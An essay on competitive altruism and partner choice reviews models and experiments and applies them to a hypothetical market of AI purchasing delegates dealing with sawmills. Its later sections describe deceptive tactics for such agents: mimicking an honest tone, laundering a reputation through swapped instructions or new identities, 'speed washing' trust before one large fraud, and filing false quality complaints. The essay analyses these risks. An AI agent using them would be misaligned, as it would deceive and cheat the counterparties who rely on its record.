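A different kind of model reaches the same zero-gain outcome and also suggests a way to avoid it. *Why cooperation is not running away* (Geoffroy, Baumard and André, 2019) models how much individuals will invest in cooperation when they can accept a partner or keep looking. It uses adaptive dynamics, a method that tracks how a trait changes as slightly different mutants replace earlier individuals.

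In the first version of the model, every individual has a fixed level of choosiness that does not depend on how cooperative it is. When individuals lose little by changing partners, investment rises past the point where it benefits anyone, and when they lose nothing, it rises until they earn only what they would have earned without cooperating.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose that help at level g adds 4g to the partner's payoff and subtracts g² from the giver's, and that both partners give the same amount.

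| Level each partner gives | Value received | Cost | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The pair does best at level 2, but a chooser always prefers a partner that gives 3, because the chooser receives 12 instead of 8 and the partner bears the burden. When partners are easy to replace, choosers can hold out for more. An individual that nobody accepts gets nothing, so it will raise its offer as long as a partnership still leaves it better off than having none. Offers therefore rise past 2 and stop only near 4.

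Geoffroy and colleagues then draw on matching theory, the branch of economics that studies who pairs up with whom, to let individuals adjust their choosiness to their own cooperativeness. Generous individuals can now insist on generous partners, while stingy ones settle for partners like themselves. As the difficulty of changing partners falls toward zero, investment approaches the socially optimal level instead of exceeding it.

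The table also shows why this works. An individual that gives 3 in a population that mostly gives 2 would lose by accepting a partner that gives 2, because it would receive 8 and give up 9. It turns such partners down and waits for another individual that gives 3, and the two earn 3 each. Individuals that give 2 also pair up with one another and earn 4 each, and those that give 1 do the same and earn 3 each. Once similar individuals pair up, giving more still gets you a more generous partner, but above level 2 you give up more than you gain from the better partner.

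Erol Akçay, who handled the peer review of *Why cooperation is not running away*, explains that if partners match perfectly, selection acts on the pair as a unit and so favors the level of cooperation that gives the pair the highest total payoff. Under fixed choosiness, an individual can gain at its partner's expense, which lowers the pair's total.

Perfect matching and proportional reward come from quite different models, but both prevent overshoot in much the same way, by making what an individual receives correspond to what it gives. Overshoot begins when a slightly better offer brings a disproportionately better return.

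Akçay thought earlier versions of the paper had overstated the runaway, for two reasons. Individuals may die while they search, so leaving an acceptable partner carries a risk beyond the search cost. And because cooperators tend to stay paired, the available partners are worse than the population average. Both factors make choosers more willing to keep their current partners, which limits how much they can demand. The 2008 model in which choosiness and cooperativeness evolve together already included both. Akçay still accepted the main result, that adjustable choosiness can select against wasteful cooperation.

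A mill survives while it looks for a customer, but it may lose a season's sales, and the buyers without a supplier will often be those that other mills have dropped. So the bidding among delegates would probably stop somewhat short of the frictionless extreme.

A little evidence from machines suggests that matching can work. ANR, the French research funding agency, describes research published in 2020 on swarms of learning robots, in which conditional partner choice led to socially optimal cooperation "under specific conditions". For delegates, those conditions would include both sides being able to judge and refuse each other. A buyer that pays within ten days would have to be able to refuse a mill that ships late and find one that ships on time. If only the mills could choose, buyers would go back to outbidding one another.

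A marketplace's design could matter as much as its delegates. A platform that sent each mill only the top-rated buyer would make z very high, since a tiny lead in the ratings would win all the business. A platform that spread orders in proportion to past conduct would keep z near 1.

### Display before selection and terms within a deal

The models don't distinguish between being generous before the mill chooses a delegate and offering the mill better terms that take effect only if it chooses that delegate. The difference would matter to a furniture maker. What follows is an inference from the models, and no one has tested it on delegates.

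Suppose the three buyers are competing for a run of deals worth 10. If each delegate tries to impress the mill by buying a trial load of oak that its principal has no use for, at a loss of 3, the winner ends up with 7 and the other two lose 3 each. If each delegate instead promises better terms that would cost its principal 9 over the run, the winner keeps 1 and the losers pay nothing. The buyers keep 1 in total either way, but with trial loads, two of the three principals lose money and may replace their generous delegates.

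A buyer can also afford a larger concession when it pays only if it wins. In the earlier example, where generosity raised a buyer's chance of winning from one in three to 0.6, display was worthwhile up to a cost of about 2.7. A concession within the deal is worthwhile up to about 4.4, because the buyer has a 40% chance of not paying it.

Terms within a deal are less likely to be wasteful, too, as long as the buyer can offer money. Suppose one delegate offers a favor that costs its principal 3 and is worth 1 to the mill. A rival can make the same offer without the favor and pay 2 more for the oak. The mill then gets 2 instead of 1, and the rival spends 2 instead of 3, so the rival's offer wins. Competition may still drive the winner's profit close to zero, but most of what the winner gives up then goes to the mill. Display, by contrast, can be a loss for everybody. The mill might gain very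 little from selling three trial loads that nobody needed if it had to turn away other orders to cut them.

Promised terms, such as payment within ten days, count as a bid only if the mill can rely on them. Hammerstein and Noë note that human trade often involves binding contracts, while other organisms that trade have to prevent cheating without them. If the mill cannot enforce a promise, it has to judge buyers by their past conduct, so buyers must bear the burden of good conduct before they know whether it will win them anything.

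However, that money is not always lost. A buyer that gives up 2 by dealing honestly on its first order has wasted it if only one mill sees the order and that mill then picks somebody else. If twenty mills can see the same record, the 2 improves the buyer's chances with all of them.

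## Whether people outbid each other in generosity

A buyer that deals honestly before it has a contract is betting that some mill will notice and choose it over rival buyers. Experimenters have put people in similar situations for two decades. People reliably give more when others will see what they give, but that alone doesn't show competitive altruism, because they may want to earn good treatment or avoid disapproval even when they have no rivals. To detect competition, experimenters have to compare people whom others only watch with people whom others will also choose between.

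### Separating competition from being watched

Barclay published an early comparison of this kind in 2004, seven years before the model of bidding. The experiment also forms a chapter of Barclay (2005), *Reputational Benefits of Altruism and Altruistic Punishment*. It involved 120 people in groups of four. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 lab dollars and could put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each dollar returned only 40 cents to its contributor. Players used pseudonyms, and the experimenter wrote their contributions on a blackboard.

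A trust game followed, in which a player could send money to another, the experimenter tripled it, and the recipient decided how much to send back. While contributing, ten groups knew only that another game for money would follow. Ten others knew that each player could later send up to $10 to each of the other three. The last ten knew that each player would have to pick one person and could send that person up to $30.

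Knowing about the trust game raised contributions, but competing for a single place made no overall difference beyond that. A difference appeared only in the last round, when players in such games usually give less. Contributions fell by an average of 3.20 dollars per group where players could trust everyone, and rose by 1.28 dollars where they had to pick one person. That gap of 4.48 dollars is about a ninth of the 40 dollars a group could contribute in a round. Barclay presents this as the first experimental evidence of competitive altruism in humans, but it rests on one round and ten groups in each condition.

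Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, designed a cleaner test. Two players could each give between 0 and 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled what they gave. A third person, who had taken no part so far, then played the same game with one of the two. The experiment had three versions:

| Third player knows what the two gave | Who decides the pairing | What could motivate a gift |
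|---|---|---|
| No | Chance | Goodwill toward the first partner |
| Yes | Chance | Also the hope that the third player will be generous in return |
| Yes | The third player | Also the hope of being preferred to the other giver |

Only the step from the second version to the third adds competition. People gave more in the third version than in the second, and the most generous were chosen more often. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues describe a later study with a similar design. Eight-year-olds shared more when they knew somebody might pick them, but five-year-olds did not, so competing in this way may take some foresight.

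A much larger experiment did not reproduce the result. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Tommaso Batistoni and colleagues recruited 2,253 people online and used the same three versions. Some participants could spend part of 50 cents to compensate the victim of an unfair split, and others could spend it to punish the person responsible. An observer then played a trust game with one of two such participants. Competition did not significantly raise spending on either help or punishment.

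Compared with when nobody would learn what they had done, participants spent about 5 cents more on helping when an observer would, and about 8 cents more when the observer could also choose between them. The 3-cent difference between the two observed conditions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). A rough calculation from these figures puts the true effect of choice between a decrease of 1 or 2 cents and an increase of 7 or 8. Since participants spent only 16 cents on helping on average, competition could still have a meaningful effect.

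### The size of the prize

Batistoni and colleagues think the results may have differed because Barclay and Willer gave the chosen player fresh money to play with, while the online observer might send nothing. Still, being picked online was worth about 36 cents on average. Observers sent an average of 18 cents, which the experimenters tripled to 54, and recipients returned about a third. When two helpers had given different amounts, the observer picked the more generous one in 63 of 65 cases. Someone tied with a rival could therefore raise the chance of selection from one half to nearly one by giving slightly more. By the break-even rule, that increase was worth about 17 cents.

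But participants decided once and could not know these averages. A third of those who could help or punish also got at least one question about their own incentives wrong, although excluding them did not change the result. Rivals may fail to compete for a valuable partnership because they do not realize how valuable it is or how small a lead would win it.

*Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, by Francesca Giardini and colleagues, describes another experiment, which varied the prize but not the way groups were chosen. In Valencia, 160 students took part in sessions of 16. They played two blocks of ten rounds with a common pot, and after each block they could send one another ready-made messages about who cooperated. Two randomly selected leaders then took turns picking players to form two groups of eight, which played a last round. In half of the sessions,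 both groups kept their earnings from that round, while in the other half only the group that contributed more did.

Students contributed more in the sessions where only one group could win, including in the two blocks before leaders chose partners. Giardini and colleagues conclude that partner choice increases cooperation, but leaders chose partners in both kinds of session, so comparing the sessions cannot show this. The prize may have mattered because every student ended up in a group, so being picked early was worth little unless it meant joining the group that won the money.

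In the sessions with a single winning group, students who contributed more also sent a larger share of truthful messages, a link that was weak in the other sessions. Generous players benefit from accurate gossip because it helps their generosity get rewarded, while stingy players benefit when gossip can't be trusted. Competition did not significantly raise the overall share of truthful messages, though. Students who lied also seem to have protected themselves by attributing the claim to someone else. Messages that began with "Someone told me" were false 39% of the time, compared with 22% of those that began with "I know".

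### Whether the most generous come out ahead

Outbidding a rival in generosity makes sense only if people choosing partners reward the most generous person. Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, found that the most altruistic members of a group gained the highest status and were most often preferred as partners. In *Cooperators benefit through reputation-based partner choice in economic games*, Sylwester and Roberts (2010) had people build reputations in a group game and then choose partners for a game in pairs. The more cooperative players gained from the partnerships that their reputations brought them.

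In Barclay's 2004 experiment, players sent more money to those who had contributed more. But when each player could trust only one person, the top contributor received no more than the second or third, and only the lowest contributor received significantly less.

Barclay suspects that players gave generosity less weight when there was most to gain by faking it. Each admirer could send a single "trustworthy" player 30 dollars, which the experimenter tripled to 90, and that player could keep all of it. Such skepticism by the players would have been reasonable, because a player's contributions to the pot did not predict what share of the money that player was willing to return. The amount the player had entrusted to others did predict it. Barclay and Willer likewise found that people became more skeptical of generosity when a false reputation would have paid well. In the online experiment, however,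 people who had spent more on helping did return more.

A larger prize can therefore give rivals more reason to be generous, but also give choosers more reason to doubt them. If a mill offered a ten-year contract, all three buyers would behave very well, but the mill would learn less from that than from how they behaved over a single truckload.

### Rival donors on fundraising pages

Players in most of these experiments decide at the same moment, so nobody can respond to a rival's offer. Donors on online fundraising pages can, because they see the names and amounts of those who gave earlier. Raihani and Smith (2015), in *Competitive helping in online giving*, studied 2,561 pages that runners had set up for the 2014 London Marathon. They looked for gifts that were more than £50 and at least twice the page's average so far, then compared later donors' gifts with those of earlier donors of the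 same sex.

After a large gift, men generally gave about £10 more than earlier men had. They gave another £28 when a man had made the large gift and the runner was a woman whom independent raters had placed in the top quarter for attractiveness. Women did not respond this way to other women's gifts to attractive men.

Rivalry isn't needed to explain the general rise of £10, since people may simply take an earlier gift as a guide to what is normal. The additional £28 is harder to explain that way, because donors should follow such a guide just as much on a man's page. However, Raihani and Smith observed these donations and did not run an experiment. They could infer a donor's sex from the name in fewer than half of cases, and the key comparison uses only some of the 420 large gifts they could attribute to men. They also did not know whether the runners thought better of the men who gave most.

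Much of the evidence for competitive altruism concerns men and conspicuous giving, and results for women have been less consistent. *Kill them with kindness* (Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 103 heterosexual women about using kindness and generosity strategically. On a five-point scale, the women rated their own strategic use at 2.5 on average and other women's at about 4. Those who reported more strategic kindness also scored higher on Machiavellianism (r = 0.54), a tendency to manipulate people for personal advantage, and lower on agreeableness.

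The survey offers little support for the idea that women outbid one another in generosity, because nobody in it gave anything away or faced a rival who had given more. Fisher and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They measured something closer to a readiness to use kindness as a tool. Since this readiness was linked with manipulativeness, choosers have reason to be wary of the kindest candidate.

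### Holding the generous back

A player who wants to look better than a rival can also make the rival look worse. Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested whether people do this by punishing the most generous in *Why hate the good guy?*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!”*, groups of four played five rounds in which they could donate to a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and shared it out equally. After each round, players could anonymously pay $1 to take $3 from another player. Half the groups also had an observer, who picked one player each round for a profitable two-player game.

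Without an observer, players mostly punished those who gave little, and donations rose from round to round. With an observer, players punished generous members more often, and donations did not rise. Pleasant and Barclay found that confusion, differences in donations and retaliation for earlier punishment could not explain the additional punishment of generous players. The observer both watched and chose, so this experiment, unlike Barclay and Willer's, does not separate the effect of being watched from that of competing to be chosen. But it shows that competing to be chosen does not always increase generosity, even when everyone knows that choosers want it.

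Barclay writes in The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy* that about 20% of punishment in experiments like this one is directed at the most cooperative members, and that researchers have found such punishment in every society where they have looked.

Punishment was anonymous and cheap, which matters here. Openly attacking a generous rival would make the attacker look bad to the observer, which would defeat the purpose. Similarly, if a marketplace let buyers file anonymous complaints about one another, a slow-paying buyer could report the fastest payer for an invented offense instead of paying faster itself.

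### When some partners have more to offer

Choosers care about what a partner can provide as well as how willing it is to provide it. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, studied the consequences with 336 people in groups of eight. Each participant had either 75 or 25 units to contribute in a round, and the researchers multiplied contributions by either 1.7 or 1.3, depending on who made them. Participants played in pairs for 24 rounds and split the proceeds equally. These rules give the following earnings when both partners contribute everything:

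| Pair | Each partner earns |
|---|---|
| Two rich and productive players | 127.5 |
| One rich and productive, one poor and unproductive | 80 |
| Two poor and unproductive players | 32.5 |

Everyone does better with a rich and productive partner, but a rich and productive player loses 47.5 units by accepting a poor and unproductive one. The researchers assigned the pairs in some groups and let participants rank the types of partner they wanted in others. When participants ranked the types, 65% of first choices went to the rich and productive, who ended up with each other in 73% of rounds. The poor and unproductive ended up with each other in 67% of rounds, although they had ranked their own type first in only 17%.

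Letting people choose their partners did help cooperation. People contributed a smaller share of their units over time when the researchers assigned partners, but the share did not clearly fall when people could choose. However, the gap between rich and poor widened because the players who could create the most value partnered with each other.

Generosity could not easily close this gap. A poor and unproductive player who contributed everything added 32.5 units to the shared proceeds, while a rich and productive player who contributed only half added nearly 64. Participants also ranked types rather than individuals, so a poor player could not stand out with an excellent record. If mills could see individual records, a scrupulous small workshop might do somewhat better, but it would still have trouble competing with an only fairly honest manufacturer that ordered ten times as much oak.

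Snijder, Stallen and Gross then studied how people respond to the problem when they can restrict partner choice, in a 500-participant experiment titled *Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice*. Forcing unequal players together reduced inequality, but it also reduced cooperation and total earnings, according to the University of Zurich. People with no stake in the outcome tended to put equality first, while players favored whichever restrictions benefited them. The operator of a marketplace for delegates might well act as the players did, particularly if it earned a commission on large orders.

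### Bargains and markets

In the experiments so far, people gave first and hoped somebody would choose them later. Rivals can also compete by offering a better deal. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues let chimpanzees do this with grapes. Two proposers could each offer some of their eight grapes to a third chimpanzee, which could accept only one offer. The chosen proposer kept its remaining grapes, and the other got nothing.

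The chimpanzees' offers were no higher on average with a rival proposer (about 2.5 grapes) than without one (about 3). But with a rival, they started lower and were more likely to end a session with a higher offer than they began with (57% compared with 37%). They often raised an offer after a rejection, though this may just mean that they tried something else when the last attempt failed.

Better evidence of outbidding comes from trials in which the second proposer could see the first proposer's offer. By the last session, chimpanzees that had just been rejected topped offers of up to four grapes more often than a simulation without rivalry predicted. They seldom topped offers of five or more, when winning would have left them with at most two grapes. The chimpanzees may have been competing, but not hard enough to make the responder better off overall.

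Humans in the same position compete much harder. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues report that when several people made offers and one responder could accept only one, the offers rose rapidly in the responder's favor. This is close to ordinary price competition, and it requires no trust because responders see exactly what they will get.

A mill can't be sure what it will get from a buyer, who can offer a high price and then invent quality complaints. Economists have studied markets with this problem, usually with the roles reversed, so the buyer pays before learning whether the seller is honest. *Competition Fosters Trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) found that these markets achieved about a third of the possible gains when buyers could identify sellers, four times as much as when sellers were anonymous. Showing buyers every seller's complete history made no further difference. Letting buyers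 choose among sellers almost eliminated the trust problem, even when they had very little information.

More information thus did little for buyers who could not switch sellers. The sellers could only honor or abuse a buyer's trust, so the experiment could not show whether they would have gone beyond honesty to win customers, though honesty alone would be a great improvement for the sawmill.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether this benefit survives price competition. *Does Competition Promote Trust and Trustworthiness in Online Trading?* (Bolton, Loebbecke and Ockenfels, 2008) found that competition among strangers usually increased trustworthiness and always increased total gains from trade. Buyers generally refused to deal with a seller with a bad reputation, even at a substantial discount. But *Price Competition and Reputation in Markets for Experience Goods* (Huck, Lünser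 and Tyran, 2016) found that markets worked less well when sellers set their own prices than when prices were fixed, because buyers gave too little attention to reputation.

The two results differ on how much weight buyers give a seller's record when they can also compare prices. Price would also distract a mill choosing among furniture makers, because each delegate's bid states what it will pay for oak, while its habit of canceling orders appears only in its record, which the mill may not be able to see.

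## What choosers must be able to see

A sawmill choosing among three purchasing delegates might have four kinds of evidence. It might see a single act, such as one invoice paid on time. It might see a record of acts, such as two years of payments and cancellations at other mills. It might have evidence of a delegate's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave, including in situations it hasn't met yet. Or it might be able to verify a built-in constraint, such as ordering software that cannot cancel an order once the mill has started cutting.

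A single act may be accidental or staged. A record of past acts is better evidence, but only about similar situations. If a delegate has handled only small orders, its record doesn't show how it would act on a large one, where it could gain more by cheating. Knowing the delegate's disposition would help the mill predict its conduct in new situations too, but nobody can observe a disposition directly, so the mill has to infer it. A constraint prevents certain conduct whatever the delegate's disposition, but it leaves other conduct open, so a delegate that cannot cancel orders can still invent quality complaints.

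### How much visibility is enough

The break-even rule compares the cost of generosity with its expected reward when the mill always sees the generous act. If the mill sees it only some of the time, the expected reward shrinks in proportion. Suppose that honesty costs a buyer 2, the partnership is worth 10, and honesty raises the buyer's chance of being chosen by 0.3 when the mill sees it. The expected reward is 3 if the mill always sees the honesty, but only 1.5, less than the cost, if the mill sees it half the time. For honesty to pay, the mill has to see it more than two-thirds of the time.

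Errors do even more damage. Suppose the mill always receives a report on each buyer, but the reports are wrong equally often about honest and dishonest buyers. When 80% of reports are right, honesty raises a buyer's chance of a good report only from 20% to 80%, which cuts the expected reward for honesty from 3 to 1.8. In this example, honesty is no longer worthwhile once one report in six is wrong.

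Buyers will also be generous where choosers can see it. If a marketplace publishes payment dates but not disputes over quality, a buyer's delegate can pay every invoice early and recover the money through false complaints.

### Help that nobody sees

Pat Barclay's *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* examines how observed and unobserved help change as partners become easier to replace. Unobserved help benefits the helper only by keeping a useful partner around.

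Suppose a mill is short of cash and has a 0.3 chance of surviving until the next deal. Its regular buyer can pay an invoice early, which costs the buyer 1 and raises the mill's chance to 0.8. Each deal brings the buyer 3 and costs it 1. At the usual survival rate, the partnership would last about 1.43 more deals, so it is worth about 2.86 to the buyer. If the mill fails, the buyer finds an equally good replacement with probability f.

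If nobody will learn of the early payment, its benefit to the buyer is 0.5 × (1 − f) × 2.86, where f is the chance of finding a replacement. If everyone will learn whether the buyer paid early, and everyone treats a refusal to help as cheating, a buyer that refuses loses both the mill and any replacement. Helping then secures the full value of whichever partner the buyer ends up with, which is (0.8 + 0.2f) × 2.86.

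| Chance of finding a replacement (f) | Benefit of unobserved help | Benefit of observed help if everyone condemns refusal | Benefit of observed help if one in five condemns refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.46 | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 2.63 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.86 | 0.57 |

Helping costs 1, so unobserved help is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a replacement is below 0.3. When everyone condemns refusal, observed help is always worthwhile, and its net benefit grows as replacement gets easier, because the buyer is more likely to need the next mill's good opinion.

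In the last column, few observers hold a refusal against the buyer, so easy replacement reduces even observed help, which stops being worthwhile once f passes about 0.58. Partner choice strengthens the case for observed help only if the share of observers who condemn refusal exceeds the share of the risk that the help removes, which here is 0.5 out of 0.7, or about 71%. Observation itself never reduces help in the model.

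Barclay warns that partner choice may produce superficial cooperation, in which individuals help when others are looking and switch partners when their current one is in real trouble. In experiments by Barclay and Pleasant, people were less willing to pay anonymously to keep a partner in the game when a good alternative was available. Partner choice has better effects when partnerships are short anyway, and when an individual can work with several partners at once instead of swapping one for another.

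If software makes partners easy to replace, delegates might cooperate very well in public but have very little loyalty to their partners. For example, a mill in financial difficulty could lose its best-rated customers first.

A chooser can sometimes find evidence of help that nobody was supposed to see. A favor may come to light by accident, or the condition of a delegate's other partners may offer a clue. If the mills that sell to one buyer keep doing better than its visible conduct would suggest, the buyer may be treating them well in private. Barclay proposes this for future work, but it has a weakness in the sawmill market, since strong mills may attract strong buyers.

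### When generosity is an honest signal

A mill that sees a buyer pay early still doesn't know whether the buyer will behave well later. According to signaling theory, early payment is good evidence of a hidden quality if paying early is worthwhile only for buyers that have it.

Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, work out when this holds for helpful acts. In their model, each member of a group is either high or low quality and can provide a benefit to everyone else. Providing it lowers a high-quality member's payoff by c and a low-quality member's by a larger amount, c′. Each member then picks an ally, and a member gains s each time someone picks them. If a share p of the group is high quality and only those members provide the benefit, everyone picks from among them, so each provider gains s/p on average. The signal stays honest as long as s/p is more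 than c but less than c′.

With s = 1, c = 2 and c′ = 5, the results for reliable and unreliable buyers are:

| Share of reliable buyers | Reward for signaling | Reliable buyer's net gain | Unreliable buyer's net gain from faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 60% | 1.67 | −0.33 | −3.33 |

The signal is honest only when between 20% and 50% of buyers are reliable. Below 20%, looking reliable is so valuable that unreliable buyers fake it. Above 50%, so many reliable buyers split the reward that each one's share is too small to justify signaling.

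Gintis and colleagues show that a signal can work even if reliable buyers lose nothing by sending it (c = 0) or benefit from it, provided that unreliable buyers would lose too much by faking it. Only the honest outcome is stable when reliable buyers lose nothing by signaling. If they do lose something, a market in which nobody signals or looks for signals is also stable, and it takes some accident for signaling to start.

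This argument doesn't require the signal to help anybody. People have advertised their wealth by destroying it, and a strong man can advertise his strength by bullying. Gintis and colleagues give several reasons why helpful signals may nonetheless be favored. A generous act may show how the signaler will treat allies, and it may also attract a bigger audience. If only half the group sees a signal, it brings half the reward, so when two signals require the same sacrifice, the one with the larger audience benefits the signaler more.

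A signal may reveal a quality other than the one the chooser cares about. A rich furniture maker can easily pay early whether or not it plans to cheat later, so early payment may only show that it is rich. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird et al., 2021) distinguishes signals of ability from signals of intent. A signal of intent works when the sacrifice it requires is worthwhile only for those who mean to stay and collect the benefits of cooperation.

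In the sawmill market, five honest deals earn a buyer 10 more than mutual defection would. A buyer that cheats on the first deal and loses the contract earns only 4 more, because it gets 5 once instead of 1. If every buyer has to spend 6 to be considered, the honest buyer still comes out 4 ahead and the cheating buyer loses 2, so only the honest buyer applies. But if the contract covers just one deal, honesty gains 2 and cheating gains 4, so any fee that deters the cheating buyer also deters the honest one.

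Even under the longer contract, a buyer that behaves well for four deals and cheats on the fifth gains 12, so it can afford any display that an honest buyer can. Costly signals may keep out delegates that want quick money, but not patient ones that know when the relationship will end.

Barclay and colleagues extend the argument to signals of how much one individual values another. They use the example of the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, whose women hunt small animals and share the meat at a common hearth. Better hunters give away a larger proportion of their catch, often keeping little. Generous women tend to hunt together, and their good reputation depends on the proportion they give, not just the amount. A mill could judge buyers similarly by comparing what a concession costs a buyer with what that buyer can afford. But it would need to know the buyer's finances,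 which the buyer has good reason to keep private.

*Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing, and Signaling* (Hopkins, 2014) models signaling as part of competition for partners. Altruists who are good at understanding other people's minds gain a greater advantage over non-altruists when they can signal their altruism. The signals are costly, but altruists benefit from sending them because they attract better partners.

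### Why successful signals attract mimics

The economist Robert Frank argued that people may have evolved signals of honesty that they cannot easily control. A blush can embarrass someone by exposing a lie, but Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that being known to blush can be a great advantage when a situation requires trust. People with a visible conscience get offers that others would never make to someone who only calculates.

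Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, sees a basic difficulty with theories of this kind. If people reward others for visible signs of a conscience, such as blushing, evolution would favor selfish people who show those signs without having a conscience. In a 2011 survey, Robson and Samuelson added that tightened lips or flashing eyes may reveal people's feelings, but that these signals also evolved. They concluded that a complete theory must jointly explain how preferences, signals about preferences and reactions to those signals evolve.

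In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2015) model individuals who differ in what they want and how clever they are. Cleverness itself lowers fitness, but a cleverer individual can completely deceive a less clever one about its preferences and intentions. Two equally clever individuals see each other's preferences accurately.

Heller and Mohlin find that even when deception is possible, a population can be stable only if its members achieve the best joint outcome. Otherwise, newcomers could imitate the existing members when dealing with them and do better among themselves. The result depends heavily on the assumption that equals can read each other. When Heller and Mohlin assume the opposite, populations can also get stuck in worse outcomes.

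In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would gain by defecting from the best joint outcome, the main version of the model has no stable population. So the model gives no reason to expect cooperators in the sawmill market to be safe from mimics, and it suggests that the mix of types would keep shifting.

*Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing and Signalling* (Hopkins, 2010), an earlier version of the paper on signals of altruism, reaches a more hopeful result. Once altruists are established and signaling, newcomers who understand others equally well but lack altruism cannot displace them. Much of the dispute between the two models depends on their different assumptions about what keeps signals honest. Mimics will spread if a selfish type can produce the signal as easily as an altruist, but they may not if the signal is harder to produce without the real trait.

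Some members of a population may mimic while others don't. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) analyzes people who pretend to belong to a different social group to gain some benefit. The number who pretend and the effort others put into detecting them depend on each other. In biology, *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* reaches a similar conclusion about signals in general, arguing that stable signals need only be honest on average and that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

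A signal often only has to be honest on average to be useful to a chooser. If 80% of the buyers that pay early also deal honestly later, compared with 50% of all buyers, the mill is better off choosing early payers, even though one in five of them will cheat it.

AI delegates have no close equivalent to blushing, which can involuntarily reveal a person's disposition. A furniture maker can instruct an exploitative delegate to write in the same frank and considerate style as an honest one, with almost no extra effort. The delegate's tone is therefore poor evidence of its disposition, and a mill would do better to look for something that an exploitative delegate can't easily copy.

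### Proof, and what silence reveals

One thing choosers must be able to see is proof. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who can prove how good their product is will end up revealing it, even when no law requires them to. The argument also applies to buyers. Suppose five furniture makers buy wood from mills and honor 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of their orders. Each can prove its figure at no cost, and none can fake one. The mills give better treatment to buyers they expect to be more reliable.

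If all five buyers stay silent, mills expect the average, 50%. The buyers at 90% and 70% therefore do better by proving their figures. Mills then know that the remaining buyers average only 30%, so the buyer at 50% also proves its figure. That lowers the average to 20%, and the buyer at 30% does the same. Any buyer still silent must be the worst. Nobody has to punish silence for this to happen, because mills can infer that a buyer with a good figure would have proved it.

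*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's lifetime costs. A wary customer would wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

The argument fails if proof is expensive. Suppose that proving a figure costs a buyer as much as it would gain if mills expected it to be 25 points more reliable. The buyers at 90% and 70% still prove their figures. The buyer at 50% stays silent, because proof would leave it with the equivalent of 25%, while mills expect the three silent buyers to honor 30% of orders. If proof costs the equivalent of 45 points, even the best buyer stays silent.

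It also fails if some good buyers have no proof to offer. A new furniture maker has no record, so mills cannot tell whether it is hiding something. The more such newcomers there are, the more easily a cheat can pass as one.

Choosers have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and many people don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player knew a fact and could reveal it to another. Players revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as the theory predicts. But many of the players receiving the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Those who withheld information were right on average about how the others would react, so they could tell when withholding would help them. A delegate acting for the mill might be more consistent, since its principal could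 instruct it to treat missing proof as bad news.

False claims also have to be detectable. If a buyer can invent a figure and nobody checks, all five will claim 90%, and mills will learn nothing from the claims or from silence.

Finally, the buyer must gain by revealing the trait. The mill might like a delegate that can never walk away from a negotiation, but the furniture maker would want to hide that constraint, because a mill that knew about it could keep raising its price. Proving a trait might also expose other information. The delegate's instructions may show that it must honor its orders, but they may also contain the highest price it can pay. A useful proof would confirm the promise without revealing that price.

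A built-in constraint may suit this argument better than a track record, because the principal of a new delegate with no history could still prove what its software cannot do. If such proofs became common and easy to produce, mills could reasonably avoid any delegate without one, but while they are rare, a delegate may lack one just because it uses an older system. How principals behave when counterparties can see a constraint only imperfectly is a separate question, but it affects whether principals would choose the constraint at all.

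### Whether an AI agent's past predicts its future

Records help a mill only if the agent it deals with tomorrow will act like the agent that earned the record. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that this condition fails for agents built on language models. Such an agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the agent's name. They compare rating it to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, because the score belongs to a name that may refer to different actors on different days.

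They describe three ways to launder a reputation, all of which would work in the sawmill market:

- A furniture maker builds up two years of good conduct, then changes the delegate's instructions so that it cancels orders whenever prices fall. The record stays in place.
- A delegate with a bad record disappears, and the furniture maker returns with an identical one under a new name.
- Somebody copies a trusted delegate's behavior, alters the copy, and relies on its resemblance to the original to win trust.

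Some systems already allow the first method. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent reputation on the Ethereum blockchain, ties an agent's identity to a wallet address, so an operator can replace the software behind the address and keep the reputation.

Software can also build a record very fast. Hu and colleagues describe "speed washing", in which an agent completes many small transactions honestly within hours and then exploits the resulting trust in one large one. Suppose a delegate gives up $2 on each of 200 small orders, $400 in all, and then cheats a mill of $5,000. A mill that counts good deals would find 200 in the delegate's favor, but they are almost no evidence of honesty once the mill considers how little the delegate could have stolen in each.

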